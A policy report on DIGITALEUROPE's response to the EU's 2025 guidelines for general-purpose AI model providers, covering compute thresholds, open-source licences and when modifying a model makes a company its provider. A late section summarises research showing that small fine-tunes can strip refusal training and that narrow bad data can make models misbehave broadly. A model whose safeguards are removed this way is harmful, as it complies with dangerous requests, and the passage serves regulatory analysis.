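# DIGITALEUROPE's submission on the EU guidelines for general-purpose AI model providers

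## The 2025 consultation and DIGITALEUROPE's response

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as recruitment software. One chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, like the models behind chatbots. In April and May 2025, a few months before that chapter began to apply, the European Commission consulted on guidelines to clarify which models and companies it covers.

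DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels trade association for the digital industry, argued in its paper *Digital simplification package* (4 June 2025) that companies should not take on a model developer's duties merely because they use or adapt someone else's model.

### What the Act requires of model providers

The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. They apply whether or not the provider charges for the model, and wherever the provider is based. The AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises these providers, published a working document for comment, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which covers the duties article by article.

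Article 53 contains four duties for every provider of a general-purpose AI model:

- keep technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can request;
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their own AI systems;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

A provider can write one copyright policy for all its models, but it must prepare documentation and a training summary for each model, and update the documentation with each new version. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Developers are exempt from the documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and key information public. They must still provide the copyright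 policy and the training summary.

A second tier covers systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose AI models with high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against attack. The open-source exemptions do not apply to these models.

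### Why it was unclear who is covered

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model without giving a numerical threshold. Recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, comes closest to giving one. Under it, a model with at least a billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) should count as general-purpose if its developer trained it on "a large amount of data", but the recital does not specify how much data is large. The AI Office expected "many entities" to have to work out whether they were providers.

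Modified models posed a second problem. Recital 97 recognises that fine-tuning an existing model (training it further, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset) can produce a new one, and Recital 109 limits the modifier's duties to the modification. Neither specifies how much change produces a new model. If a bank fine-tuned a large developer's model on financial text and offered the result to its clients, it might become the provider of a new general-purpose AI model, with documentation to write and a training summary to publish, or it might simply be a customer. DIGITALEUROPE wrote that this uncertainty was already deterring companies from investing, but cited no survey or named case.

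Guidelines can settle part of this. The Commission alone enforces the rules for model providers, so its published interpretation is a good forecast of how it will treat a company. But guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union, which alone can interpret the Act authoritatively, could rule differently.

Article 51(2) of the Act sets the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so the Commission's guidelines could not change it and could only explain how to count compute towards it. The Commission itself set the much lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, and raised it from 10^22 FLOP in the April draft to 10^23 in the final text.

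Because of this limit, DIGITALEUROPE wanted the Act itself amended. It argued that without an amendment, "the Commission's upcoming guidelines alone may not be enough to reassure deployers", the companies that use AI.

### How training compute is estimated

The AI Office chose training compute mostly by elimination. It thought that a list of qualifying tasks would be impossible to write and that existing benchmarks were too immature. It also wanted a test that a small company could apply to itself. It conceded that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

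For large models built on the transformer, the design behind most language models, the European Commission offered a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters active each time the model processes an input, and D is the number of training examples, which for text means tokens (words or fragments of words). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forward to make a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Running it backward to work out how each parameter should change takes about four.

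The working document applies this to an unnamed language model with 1.1 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1.1 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^22 FLOP

A provider can instead estimate compute from its hardware use, multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. For the same model, about 35,000 chip-hours at 300 trillion operations per second and 56% utilisation give 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP. The two results differ by roughly 7%, slightly more than the 5% margin within which the AI Office presumed approximations to be valid. But providers could choose either method, and the difference will rarely matter for a threshold set at a power of ten. The systemic-risk threshold is about 500 times higher than these results. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach it after roughly 17 trillion tokens.

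Deciding which compute to include in the total is harder than applying the formula. The AI Office proposed counting the compute used for the main training run, later fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, but not for earlier experiments or tools that improve the model only while it is in use. If a company built a model by combining existing ones, the compute used to build those models would also count. Because a company that buys synthetic data may be unable to find out how much compute was used to generate it, the draft let providers make a reasonable estimate and document their method.

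### The consultation and its timetable

The European Commission's *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the press release that opened the consultation, invited model providers, companies building on their models, civil society, academics and public authorities to respond within thirty days. Besides the definitions and the compute estimates, the draft covered open-source releases, models already on the market, enforcement, and the benefits of signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet their obligations.

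The AI Office had hoped to publish the guidelines and the code in May or June, but both were delayed until July. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out fifteen days before the obligations began.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 22 April 2025 | The Commission opens the consultation |
| 22 May 2025, noon | The consultation closes |
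| 4 June 2025 | DIGITALEUROPE publishes its paper on changing the AI Act |
| 10 July 2025 | Independent experts deliver the Code of Practice |
| 18 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final guidelines |
| 2 August 2025 | Providers' obligations begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 |

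The European Commission has reported little about who responded to the consultation. Its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) mentions input from "hundreds of stakeholders" and advice from a pool of experts convened by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. It gives no breakdown of the stakeholders by sector or country.

Some respondents published their own answers. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe published its *Consultation Response* (2025), dated 15 May. The Business Software Alliance followed a week later with *BSA Warns EU’s GPAI Models Guidelines Create Uncertainty, Not Clarity* (2025), objecting that a rigid compute threshold could misidentify the companies the law covers. These other lobbies' positions are not evidence of what DIGITALEUROPE wrote.

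### DIGITALEUROPE and its members

DIGITALEUROPE's members include companies and national trade associations such as Germany's Bitkom and Britain's techUK. In June 2025 it claimed to represent over 45,000 businesses. It had given the same figure in October 2023, when it counted 105 corporate members and 41 national associations, so nearly all of those businesses must have belonged through a national association. In July 2026 it claimed over 56,000 businesses on its *Mission & Values* page.

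DIGITALEUROPE's members include both developers and users of AI models. A position paper by DIGITALEUROPE (2023) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon alongside Bosch, Bayer, Banco Santander and Philips, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. The list predates the consultation by eighteen months, but Google was certainly still a member when the consultation took place. Representatives of Google and Intel left the executive board only at the election of 4 June 2025, after the consultation had closed and on the date of the association's AI paper (DIGITALEUROPE, 2025).

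Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, has described DIGITALEUROPE as mainly a voice for Big Tech. In a February 2026 statement, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) called this incorrect, saying that such companies are a small part of its membership, that each member has one vote and that all corporate members pay the same fee. Equal votes limit a large company's formal weight, but they do not determine whose staff do the drafting.

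The two groups of members also want somewhat different things from the guidelines. A manufacturer that fine-tunes a bought model mainly wants to avoid becoming a provider. Google is a provider on any reading, so it has more reason to care about how heavy the duties are and what happens to models it has already released. The June paper contains requests that would help both groups.

The association had opposed much of this part of the Act before it became law. In October 2023, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act trilogues* (2023) called for a "light-touch approach" to general-purpose AI. Its full position paper argued that a model's developer cannot control every risk in the products that others build on it. A month later, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023), issued with its national members, backed limiting the rules for foundation models (a common term for large models of this kind) to transparency.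 It also argued that nobody could measure which models were "high-impact". EU lawmakers still made high-impact capabilities the test for classifying a model as a systemic risk, and attached a compute figure to the test. By 2025 DIGITALEUROPE was arguing about which models belonged in that category.

### What survives of its response

Web searches found no copy of a DIGITALEUROPE submission to the consultation, nor any page confirming its date or form. DIGITALEUROPE's *Artificial Intelligence & Data* page does not list one, but it shows only about ten recent items, so this is weak evidence that no submission was made. This report therefore takes the association's views from the paper of 4 June 2025, which does not mention a consultation response.

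That paper is still close evidence. DIGITALEUROPE published it thirteen days after the consultation closed, and its drafters had evidently followed the AI Office's plans, since they borrow its distinction between a "distinct model" and a mere "model version" and attribute it to the upcoming guidelines. Three of the paper's requests bear directly on the guidelines:

- A company that modifies a model should become a provider only if the modification is substantial and results in a new general-purpose model.
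- Compute should serve as a first filter, with a model's generality, breadth of functions and risk context also assessed.
- Models already on the market should stay outside most of the new rules unless their developers change them significantly.

Fourth, DIGITALEUROPE asked that models under open-source licences that forbid harmful uses keep the open-source exemption, so that developers would not be disadvantaged by adding ethical safeguards. The April draft, however, allowed a licence to require little more than credit and comparable terms for redistribution.

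The paper is a weaker guide to what the association would have told the AI Office about the draft's details. It addresses the planned package of amendments to EU digital laws, so it could ask for changes that guidelines cannot make. It does not discuss the 10^22 figure or propose another, comment on the draft's one-third rule for modified models, or ask to cut the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. It touches on systemic-risk models only indirectly, mainly through its proposals on models already on the market, authorities' access to source code and the independence of the AI Office.

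## Which models count as general-purpose

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply only to companies with general-purpose models, so a developer first has to determine whether its model qualifies.

### The April test

In its April draft, the European Commission proposed to presume that a model is general-purpose if it can generate text or images and its training used more than 10^22 FLOP. It would presume that text and image models below that figure are not general-purpose. Evidence about what a model can do would override either presumption, because Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models by their abilities and does not mention compute.

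The AI Office gave examples of models trained with 10^23 FLOP, ten times the threshold. A model could fall outside the general-purpose category if it only transcribed speech, only increased the resolution of images, or was trained only on code, since the AI Office regarded coding as a narrow set of tasks. A model trained only on speech would not be presumed general-purpose, but would still count if benchmarks showed that it could do about as much as a text model. The AI Office was therefore willing to use benchmarks for exceptions, although it thought them too immature to be the main test.

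Compute is attractive mainly because it combines Recital 98's two quantities, parameters and data, in one number. By the Commission's rule of thumb, a model with a billion parameters reaches April's threshold of 10^22 FLOP after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens, so the threshold implied that the recital's "large amount of data" was roughly that many tokens.

The AI Office called compute "currently the best metric for legal certainty". It was probably right about legal certainty, because a developer can estimate compute before training starts but can only measure the model's abilities afterwards.

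### DIGITALEUROPE's objection

DIGITALEUROPE argues in a single footnote that generality, breadth of functions and risk context should be weighed alongside compute. It accepts compute as "a useful first filter" but calls it "not a durable standalone metric", citing the technology's complexity and rapid evolution. It does not suggest how to measure any of the three additional criteria or how much of each would be enough.

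The word "standalone" was not quite fair to the April draft, which already let a company avoid the general-purpose classification by showing that its model was narrow. On generality and breadth, the disagreement was mainly about the default. Under the draft, a company above the compute threshold knew that its model counted as general-purpose unless it chose to argue otherwise. If compute is only a filter, every company above the threshold needs a further assessment before it knows whether it has any duties.

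This would narrow the scope if the association meant a filter that automatically excludes models below the threshold, since the extra criteria could then only remove more models. Small developers would have more certainty and larger ones less. If the association instead meant that regulators should weigh all the criteria for every model, a small but unusually versatile model could be covered. The footnote fits the first reading better but does not rule out the second.

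Risk context is harder to justify as part of the definition. A model that can translate, summarise and write code is general-purpose whether its customers use it for recipes or for medical advice. The Act addresses risk elsewhere, through the extra duties for systemic-risk models and the rules for finished AI systems. Guidelines cannot add risk to the definition in Article 3(63), so this part of the request would require amending the Act. It is also hard to reconcile with the association's 2023 argument that developers cannot control every risk in products that others build on their models, because it would have developers classify their models by those risks.

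The association's proposal would probably narrow the scope, but it would also reduce legal certainty somewhat. The association asked for legal certainty elsewhere in the paper and did not discuss this conflict.

### Two other industry responses

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) denied that a compute threshold offered certainty. The AI Office had said it would update its thresholds as technology developed, and BSA argued that companies, especially small ones, could not plan investments and training around a changing threshold. Its policy director for the region, Hadrien Valembois, called the figure "in essence, an arbitrary threshold". BSA preferred a qualitative test, such as whether a model has the core capabilities to pose the significant risks that the Act covers.

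That test would change too, and companies would find the changes harder to see. It would also exclude many models that Article 53 plainly covers, because the basic duties on documentation and copyright apply to every general-purpose model, including those that pose no unusual danger.

The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) said that compute was not the best metric for generality, but that 10^22 FLOP was a reasonable threshold. It wanted to refine the test by adding the range of tasks a model can perform and the kinds of input it accepts, such as text, images and video. These additions are close to DIGITALEUROPE's first two criteria, and the kinds of input are at least easy to check.

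AFME complained that many developers do not disclose their compute. It thought chip and cloud companies might have to change their terms of service to supply the figures, as they have for carbon emissions. It also asked the AI Office not to presume that "regulated, well-defined use cases" such as credit assessment are general-purpose. Here AFME confused a model with its use, since a versatile model is still versatile when a bank uses it only to assess credit.

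The consultation also asked how many models and companies the threshold would cover. AFME gave no estimate, and the Commission published none in the final guidelines. Without one, it is difficult to judge how much any of these proposals would have changed the scope in practice.

### The final test

In July the European Commission raised the compute threshold tenfold and revised the list of outputs. Under the final guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from text. The Commission singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It accepted that image and video models usually do less, but thought those that generate from text were flexible enough to include.

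The scope therefore narrowed on compute but widened slightly on outputs, because the April list did not include spoken language or video. Coding models may also be harder to exclude, because the Commission specified that "text" includes code and dropped the April example of a code-only model that could fall outside the scope. A developer could still argue that its coding model is narrow, but it can no longer cite an official example.

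The Commission now calls the test an "indicative criterion", with exceptions in both directions. A model that meets it is still not general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it lacks generality or can perform only a narrow range of tasks. A model that does not meet it can still count if it is exceptionally versatile. The guidelines list eight kinds of specialised model that would fall outside the rules even at 10^24 FLOP:

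- models for chess or video games, and models of weather or physical systems, which produce the wrong kind of output;
- models that transcribe speech, read text aloud, enlarge images, repair images, compose music or produce sound effects, if that is all they can do competently.

The Commission treats all six models in the second group as meeting the criterion and then excludes them as too narrow. The two image tools do not meet the criterion as worded, which covers images only if they are generated from text, but they would be excluded either way.

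The Commission's approach is fairly close to what DIGITALEUROPE wanted on generality and breadth. It classifies most models by compute and output type, and unusual cases by the breadth of the model's abilities. It does not consider risk context. But its examples of specialised models are easy cases, because each model does essentially one thing. The Commission gives no example of a model with many skills in a single field, such as one that drafts contracts, answers legal questions and summarises judgments, though this is where a company would most need guidance.

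A company that relies on the exception also risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the Commission later disagrees with it. The Act has a formal procedure for contesting a systemic-risk classification, but the guidelines set out no equivalent for contesting a model's classification as general-purpose.

Two changes to the counting rules affect models near the threshold. Only compute that directly updates the model's parameters now counts towards the threshold, so a developer can leave out the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Estimates can also be wrong by up to 30%, compared with 5% in the April draft. The first change could matter for small models trained on the output of much larger ones. These models may learn a great deal from relatively little compute of their own, so compute is a particularly poor measure of their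 ability.

### The four annex models under both tests

The European Commission based the April threshold on four unnamed models with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters. The table applies both tests to these models, using the April estimates and assuming that no exception applies and that the image model generates images from text.

| Model | Training compute | April test | Final test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
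| Language model, 1.1 billion parameters | 2 × 10^22 FLOP | General-purpose | Not general-purpose |
| Language model, 1 billion parameters | 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose |
| Language model, 3.8 billion parameters | 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP | General-purpose | Not general-purpose |
| Image model, 1 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | General-purpose | General-purpose |

Three of the four models meet the April test, but only one meets the final test, and narrowly. When the European Commission recalculated the image model's compute in July, it kept the 200,000 chip-hours but assumed that the chips ran at 50% of their peak speed. In April it had assumed 56%, a figure borrowed from the documentation of a different model. The new result is 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission rounded to 10^23. At 46% the model would fall just below the threshold. The permitted error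 is 30%, so a developer of this model could defend placing it on either side of the threshold.

The four models also gave weak support for the original figure. The Commission had said that models with a billion parameters typically take about 10^22 FLOP to train, but one of its billion-parameter examples had used forty times as much compute as another.

The Commission used eight models for the final guidelines. It kept the image model and the largest language model from April, dropped the other two, and added six language models that took between 1.3 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. It explained that several of the April examples were research models built by non-commercial groups, and so were "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope". This is somewhat circular, because the Commission chose its sample by deciding which models the rules should cover and then used the sample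 to decide which models they cover. Leaving out the research models does have some basis in the Act, which applies only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

The new figure also changes what "a large amount of data" means in practice. A model with a billion parameters now needs about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, ten times as many as in April. Some small commercial models were already trained on more than that. One of the new examples has only 600 million parameters but is over the threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The language model with 3.8 billion parameters, more than six times as many, is under the threshold. Recital 98 would suggest the reverse, at least on size. This comparison is better evidence for DIGITALEUROPE's complaint about compute than anything in its own paper.

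Under the higher threshold, companies that build products on models trained with between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP can no longer count on receiving documentation from the developer, even though the Commission justifies requiring it by these companies' need to understand the models they use. Copyright holders also lose the public summary of the content used to train those models.

It is unclear whether lobbying contributed to the increase. The Commission did not attribute it to any respondent, AFME had accepted the lower figure, and DIGITALEUROPE's June paper did not discuss it.

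The Commission changed the compute threshold tenfold within three months, before the rules applied. It attributed the change to its choice of examples, not to progress in AI, so the change is stronger evidence that the threshold was hard to set than that it will soon become outdated.

The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when necessary and may consider benchmarks in future. In April 2026, its web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* still carried no notice of a revision. If the training-compute threshold stays the same while developers train small models on increasing amounts of data, the rules will gradually cover more of these models.

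### Open-source models

DIGITALEUROPE wanted the open-source exemption to cover licences with responsible-use clauses, such as the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which include "acceptable use" policies against harmful or unethical applications. Older licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT place few or no limits on the purposes of use. The April draft allowed so few conditions on use that a RAIL licence would probably not have qualified.

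AFME, by contrast, complained that some companies call their software open-source while their licences severely limit how other firms can use it, and it wanted those companies to lose the exemption. It asked the Commission to adopt the definition of open-source software in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

The European Commission's final text is not entirely consistent on licence restrictions. Under one paragraph, a licence must allow use with no restrictions beyond requirements to give credit and to distribute under comparable terms. A later paragraph allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and based on objective criteria that do not unfairly single out particular users. The Commission will presumably follow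 the later paragraph because it is more specific.

DIGITALEUROPE got most of what it asked for, though not a blanket approval. A clause against using a model to build weapons would probably pass, but one against "unethical" uses in general might not, because it is hard to show that something so vague is proportionate. The Commission did not say whether RAIL licences qualify, so developers have to check them clause by clause.

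AFME did reasonably well too, because the two associations were mostly concerned with different restrictions. The Commission ruled out licences that:

- limit use to research or non-commercial purposes;
- forbid redistribution;
- require an additional licence once a product has more than a certain number of users;
- require a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

The Commission also relaxed its position on making money from open models. In April it had counted paid technical support and other services as monetisation, which would have ended the exemption except in dealings between very small companies. The final guidelines allow optional paid support and premium versions if the model itself remains free to use. A developer still loses the exemption if users must buy support to get access, or if the model is available only on the developer's own platform and users must pay or see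 paid advertisements there.

DIGITALEUROPE also asked that an open model keep its exemption when another company builds it into a proprietary product. The Commission did not address this directly, but it treats the model's developer as the provider of the model and the company that builds the product as the provider of an AI system. On that basis, using an open model in a closed product should not by itself end the developer's exemption or give the other company a model provider's duties. If the company retrains the model first, whether it takes on those duties depends mainly on how much compute the retraining uses.

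## When modifying a model makes a company its provider

Many European businesses do not develop their own general-purpose models, as a Commission spokesperson pointed out in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, The Stack's news report on the final guidelines. They adapt another company's model. The rule on modifications matters more to them than the definition of a general-purpose model, because the model they start from usually already meets that definition. If the rule makes them providers, they take on a provider's duties and face the same maximum fines as the company that trained the model.

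A company that modifies a model can become its provider even if it only uses the model in-house. Only a company that places a model on the market can be its provider, but the European Commission counts some internal use as placing on the market. This includes use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects people's rights. The rules could therefore apply to a bank that heavily modified a model and used it to help decide on loans, even if no customer ever saw the model.

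### The April rule

In both the draft and the final guidelines, the Commission borrowed a principle from the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law. Under that principle, a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

In April the European Commission said it would presume that a company was the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the compute threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose. That threshold was then 10^22 FLOP, so the cutoff for modifications was a fixed amount, about 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

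The draft threshold did not depend on how much compute was used to train the original model. Mondaq's legal commentary *Clarifying obligations under the AI Act* mistakenly gave it as a third of the original model's training compute, which became the rule only in July. The AI Office's wording was easy to misread because it referred to a third of "the training compute threshold for the original model", although it added the figure in brackets. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), published three days after the draft, reported the figure correctly.

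A modifier would also take on the heavier duties for systemic-risk models in either of two cases:

- The original was already a systemic-risk model, and the modification used more than a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3 × 10^24.
- The original was not a systemic-risk model, but its compute and the modifier's together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. This applied only if the modifier knew the original model's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it.

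The AI Office included the combined total because the original developer would have had no duty to assess the risks of such a model, and nobody else would have done so. Both cases were precautions, since the AI Office assumed that no modification at the time changed systemic risk significantly and that few or none used as much as 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Under the basic duties, a modifier would have had to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary would have covered only the data it added. A modifier outside the EU would also have needed a representative. Under the broader systemic-risk duties, the modifier would have had to notify the Commission and make a new assessment of the whole modified model, using whatever information it could get about the original.

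The AI Office thought that few modifications would reach even the lower threshold, and artificialintelligenceact.eu wrote that no publicly available model did. Both were probably too optimistic. Take a model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a company that fine-tunes it on 10 billion more. By the Commission's rule of thumb:

Original training: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

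Fine-tuning: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^10) = 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP

Under the April draft, this company would have counted as a provider. Its fine-tuning would take about 2,400 chip-hours, or a day and a half on 64 chips, assuming the same chips and utilisation as in one of the Commission's July examples. A medium-sized company could afford that much computing.

### DIGITALEUROPE's two conditions

In its June paper, DIGITALEUROPE asked that a company deploying a model become a provider only if its modifications are "both substantial and result in a new model with general-purpose capabilities". It did not say how large a change had to be to count as substantial.

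The condition about a new model is also ambiguous. It may mean only that the modified model must still be general-purpose. That would add little, because a general-purpose model normally remains one after fine-tuning, and the April draft already excluded modified models that were not general-purpose. Or it may mean that the modification itself must create general-purpose abilities, which would exempt almost any specialisation, however much compute it used. A company could then train someone else's model on trillions of tokens of medical text without having to publish anything about that text. The association wanted to protect companies that adapt models for "domain-specific use cases", which suggests it meant something close to the second reading.

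Neither condition includes risk. A company that removed a model's safeguards would arguably not have created new general-purpose abilities, so it could stay outside the rules no matter how dangerous the modified model was.

DIGITALEUROPE's complaint about the burden was fair but somewhat overstated, because Recital 109 already limited the basic duties to the modification. But a company would still have had to work out whether it was a provider, and risk a fine if it was wrong.

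DIGITALEUROPE wanted its test written into Recital 97 and Article 53. It had some reason not to rely on guidelines, since the Commission changed the basis of the calculation within three months and can change it again. But even if the law itself used the word "substantial", the Commission would decide how much is substantial until a court ruled. *EU AI Act News* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown's summary of the amendments to the Act adopted that year, lists no rule on modifications.

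### The July rule

Under the European Commission's final guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The Commission explained the switch from a fixed threshold to a relative one as a matter of equal treatment. Training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed threshold catches companies that modify large models sooner. In a ratio, the number of parameters cancels out:

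(6 × P × new tokens) / (6 × P × original tokens) = new tokens / original tokens

For models that fit the rule of thumb, a modifier therefore becomes a provider under this criterion if it trains on more than a third as much data as the original developer did. The company in the example does not, because it used 10 billion tokens, about 0.07% of the developer's 15 trillion. It would need more than 5 trillion, over 500 times what it used.

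The table shows how much fine-tuning data it takes to reach each threshold, for this model and for two small language models from the Commission's July examples.

| Original model | Original training data | April threshold | July threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million parameters | 36 trillion tokens | About 930 billion tokens | 12 trillion tokens |
| 1.54 billion parameters | 18 trillion tokens | About 360 billion tokens | 6 trillion tokens |
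| 70 billion parameters | 15 trillion tokens | About 8 billion tokens | 5 trillion tokens |

The July threshold is at least ten times the April one for any model that meets the new compute criterion for being general-purpose. In practice, this gives DIGITALEUROPE's members most of the protection the association wanted. The Commission's test is still broader in principle, because a significant change in systemic risk is enough on its own to make a company the provider, and modifications that specialise a model in one field are not exempt.

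If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for systemic-risk models and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. This fallback can be much stricter: for the 70-billion-parameter model, a modifier would reach it after about 80 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. AFME's complaint that many developers do not disclose their compute is therefore relevant here too, although the company in the example would stay below even the fallback.

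The Commission gave no evidence for choosing a third over another fraction. It expected a modification of that size to change a model significantly and involve a lot of new data. It accepted that few modifications would currently meet the criterion, which it described as "primarily forward-looking".

Some companies that fine-tune a model may not count as its modifier. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without handing over the weights. The Commission would decide case by case who had made the modification, and control of the weights may be an important factor. If the developer controls them, the customer is unlikely to become a provider under this rule.

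### Systemic-risk duties after a modification

If a company becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes the new model is also a systemic-risk model. The company must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties. The Commission did not repeat its April statement that the risk assessment must cover the whole model. However, it did not limit the assessment to the modification, as it did for the documentation, copyright policy and training summary.

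The rules for modifiers no longer include the rule on combined totals. Part of it remains in the annex on counting compute, where the European Commission tells providers that build on existing weights to include the compute used to train those weights. If a company becomes a provider under the one-third criterion and its combined total exceeds 10^25 FLOP, its model therefore seems to fall under the Act's ordinary presumption of systemic risk.

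The July criterion leaves a gap when a modification pushes a model over the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 1.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. Under the April draft, the second company would have had systemic-risk duties. Under the July criterion, it would not be a provider, because it added only 17% of the original compute. The developer's own model never reached the threshold, so nobody would have to assess the modified model's systemic risks unless the Commission found a significant change on other grounds.

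The gap exists only for original models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Below that range, any modification that takes the total past 10^25 FLOP also uses more than a third of the original compute. The range is narrow, but the AI Office had tried to prevent this situation in April, and the Commission did not explain why it dropped the rule.

### Changes by the original developer

The April draft also had a rule for developers that modify their own models. The European Commission would have treated each large pre-training run, the main run that builds a model's general abilities, as the start of a "distinct model". Later training by the same developer would have produced another distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For the systemic-risk duties, it would have done so only if it significantly changed the model's systemic risk, which the AI Office would have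 presumed above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Any other model based on the same pre-training run would have been a "model version".

For the largest developers, the lower figure was only about 0.03% of the compute of a model at the systemic-risk threshold. Routine improvements could have produced a series of distinct models, each needing its own documentation and training summary. The AI Office warned that this part of the draft was especially likely to change.

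In July the European Commission dropped both terms. A model's lifecycle now begins with the large pre-training run and includes all later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release. The Commission explained that techniques such as merging the weights of several models, or distillation (training one model to imitate another), make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A developer keeps one set of documentation up to date for each model and, if the model poses systemic risk, assesses its risks continuously.

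The outcome now depends heavily on who does the training. An outside company that further trains a model with 40% as much compute as its original training used meets the criterion for becoming a provider. If the original developer does the same work, or pays someone else to do it, the result still counts as the same model. This saves large developers a lot of paperwork, but it also removes the distinction that DIGITALEUROPE's proposal for older models relied on.

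### Small modifications with large effects

The main objection to both versions is that compute measures how much training a company did, not what the training changed. By 2025 researchers had repeatedly shown that fine-tuning on a few thousand examples or fewer can undo much of a model's training to refuse harmful requests. In some experiments that year, training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, also made models behave badly on unrelated questions.

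Changes like these use very little compute compared with the guidelines' thresholds. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model to comply with dangerous requests, using 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. That is roughly a millionth of the July threshold for that model and about 1/1,600 of the threshold in the April draft, so neither threshold would cover it. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover nearly every company that fine-tunes a large model for any purpose.

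*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis of the final rule by the law firm Orrick, notes that fine-tuning a model on new data can give it different biases and risks, perhaps without anyone updating its documentation. Hacker, in *Computer Law & Security Review*, describes companies modifying models in finance, education, medicine and industrial engineering, and warns that unclear rules increase the risk of harm to people's well-being and fundamental rights.

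The European Commission has not answered the objection directly. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and that most developers can build on existing models without excessive burden. This argument concerns the burden on developers and does not address risk.

The final guidelines imply a better answer. For systemic-risk models, the Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such a large modification. Presumably it expects the developer to foresee the effects of smaller modifications and allow for them in its risk assessment. That expectation is reasonable for the removal of safeguards, which a developer can try before release, but less convincing for fine-tuning on specialist data that the developer has never seen.

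For other general-purpose models, making the modifier a provider would do little to reduce risk. The basic duties concern documentation and copyright, so a company that removed such a model's safeguards might have to describe the change, but Article 53 would not require it to test the modified model.

The Commission has also been inconsistent about whether a modification below the threshold can make a company a provider. In the guidelines, the one-third figure is only indicative. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, another law firm's analysis, accordingly treats significant change as the core test and the figure as a rule of thumb. But in its FAQ, the Commission says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines are the more formal text and probably carry more weight. However, they give many examples of models that are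 or are not general-purpose, but no examples of modifications.

### Repeated changes and shared responsibility

The guidelines do not specify whether repeated modifications add up. If a company fine-tunes a model four times, each time using 10% of the original compute, the total exceeds the one-third threshold even though each round is well below it. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total, because the Commission looks at compute cumulatively elsewhere. Similarly, if one company adds 20% and another adds 20% to the result, the outcome may depend on whose model counts as the original.

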